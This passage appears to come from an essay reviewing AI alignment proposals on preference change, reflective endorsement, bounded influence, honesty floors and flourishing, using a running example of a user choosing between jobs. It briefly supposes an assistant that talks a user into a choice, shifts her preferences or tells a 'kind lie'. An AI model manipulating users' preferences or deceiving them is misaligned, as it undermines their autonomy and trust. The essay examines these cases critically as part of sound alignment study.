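An AI system that talks to Ana every day will change her preferences while it tries to learn them. Kanwal and Tran make this the centre of their proposal. They describe a person by layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and let all the layers change as she deals with the system. The system should improve her wellbeing subject to several constraints. One is reflective endorsement, which they write as

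D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is her state of preference at the final time T, and D measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back from time T. D is high if she can see a readily available change to what happened that she would have preferred.

But what happened also shaped the person who looks back on it, so Carlsmith's complaint that self-endorsement comes too easily applies here too. If Ana ended up glad, an assistant that talked her into either job would meet the constraint, and so would someone who brainwashed her into it.

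Kanwal and Tran therefore add a constraint that they call bounded influence. It limits the gap between Ana's average preferences under the assistant and her average preferences in a baseline case, perhaps one with little or no intervention, both at each moment and in total. This would stop the brainwasher, but it wouldn't settle Ana's choice if her weight stayed at 0.48 in the baseline case, so close to the dividing line. With a limit of 0.05 at each moment, an assistant could still leave her at 0.52 or at 0.44, and she would endorse a different job in each case.

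Comparing averages can also miss influence. Suppose Ana would stay at 0.5 without the assistant, but with it has an equal chance of ending at 0.1 or 0.9. Her average is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero, even though the assistant has changed her substantially either way. Comparing the full range of outcomes would reveal this influence, but no formula can determine which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison might be with a human tutor, and they accept that if a person's existing path includes addiction or discrimination, leaving it alone may be the wrong standard.

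Two of Kanwal and Tran's other constraints don't depend on the later Ana's approval. The system mustn't increase her factual errors about matters that shape her preferences, and the less certain it is of those preferences, the more it should keep her options open. An investigator can already use the second constraint, whichever of the three troubles he faces. For example, if job A would take Ana back after a year at job B, but B wouldn't take her back after a year at A, she could try B first. This doesn't help when both offers are final. Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, and they leave the distances, the limits and the baseline for later work, acknowledging that each involves a value judgement.

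### Doing without an extrapolated answer

Two papers from 2026 discuss coherent extrapolated volition but do not rely on it. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want AI developers to set a floor that nobody's preferences can lower. They argue that a system should pursue competence, meaning it solves the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, it should adapt to the many trade-offs on which people reasonably differ.

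One objection to coherent extrapolated volition is that it defines the right answer by what people would want, so nobody can use it without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. A floor of accurate beliefs and predictable rules requires much less, because these help with almost any goal. Developers can also check a system's forecasts against events now, without waiting for humanity to grow wiser. The two approaches would conflict if idealised people approved of a kind lie, because a system following their volition would tell it and a system with the floor would not.

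Kazeev and Phan still rely on some extrapolation, though over a short distance. They defend the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would like to have, and they recommend training systems to learn what people would prefer if they knew the consequences. They also concede that the preference for standards with an external check comes from a particular tradition. Competence must also be judged against a goal. Advice about education, for example, could be scored by earnings, by autonomy or by its effect on civic life. When the goal is contested, they leave it to the user. So a system with the floor would tell Ana the truth about both contracts, warn her against job E, and leave the choice between A and B to her.

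*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) is more ambitious, proposing that AI systems help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. It treats coherent extrapolated volition as a forerunner but doesn't assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent end point. Its target is a changing collection of goals belonging to many people and communities. The paper is a research agenda, so there is no evidence yet that a system built this way would serve people better.

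Flourishing is itself a contested standard. Laukkonen and colleagues list theories that identify it with happiness, satisfied desires, goods such as friendship and knowledge, or the exercise of virtues, and they would draw on all of them. If job A might make Ana happier while job B developed her abilities, someone would have to weigh the theories against each other, which raises the same problem of comparing scales. Laukkonen and colleagues want users to decide what a system should help them pursue, so that the system doesn't impose an answer. A user could authorise the system to hold her to her long-term goals when her immediate wishes conflict with them.

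This gives authority to the earlier Ana, whereas Kanwal and Tran's constraint gives it to the later one. If she asks an assistant at 30 to protect her free time, and at 35 would rather earn more, the assistant can't follow both preferences. Laukkonen and colleagues favour continual updating, which suggests that she could withdraw the instruction. But by then the assistant will have spent five years encouraging her to value her free time, so keeping the instruction would be weaker evidence of what she wants than dropping it.
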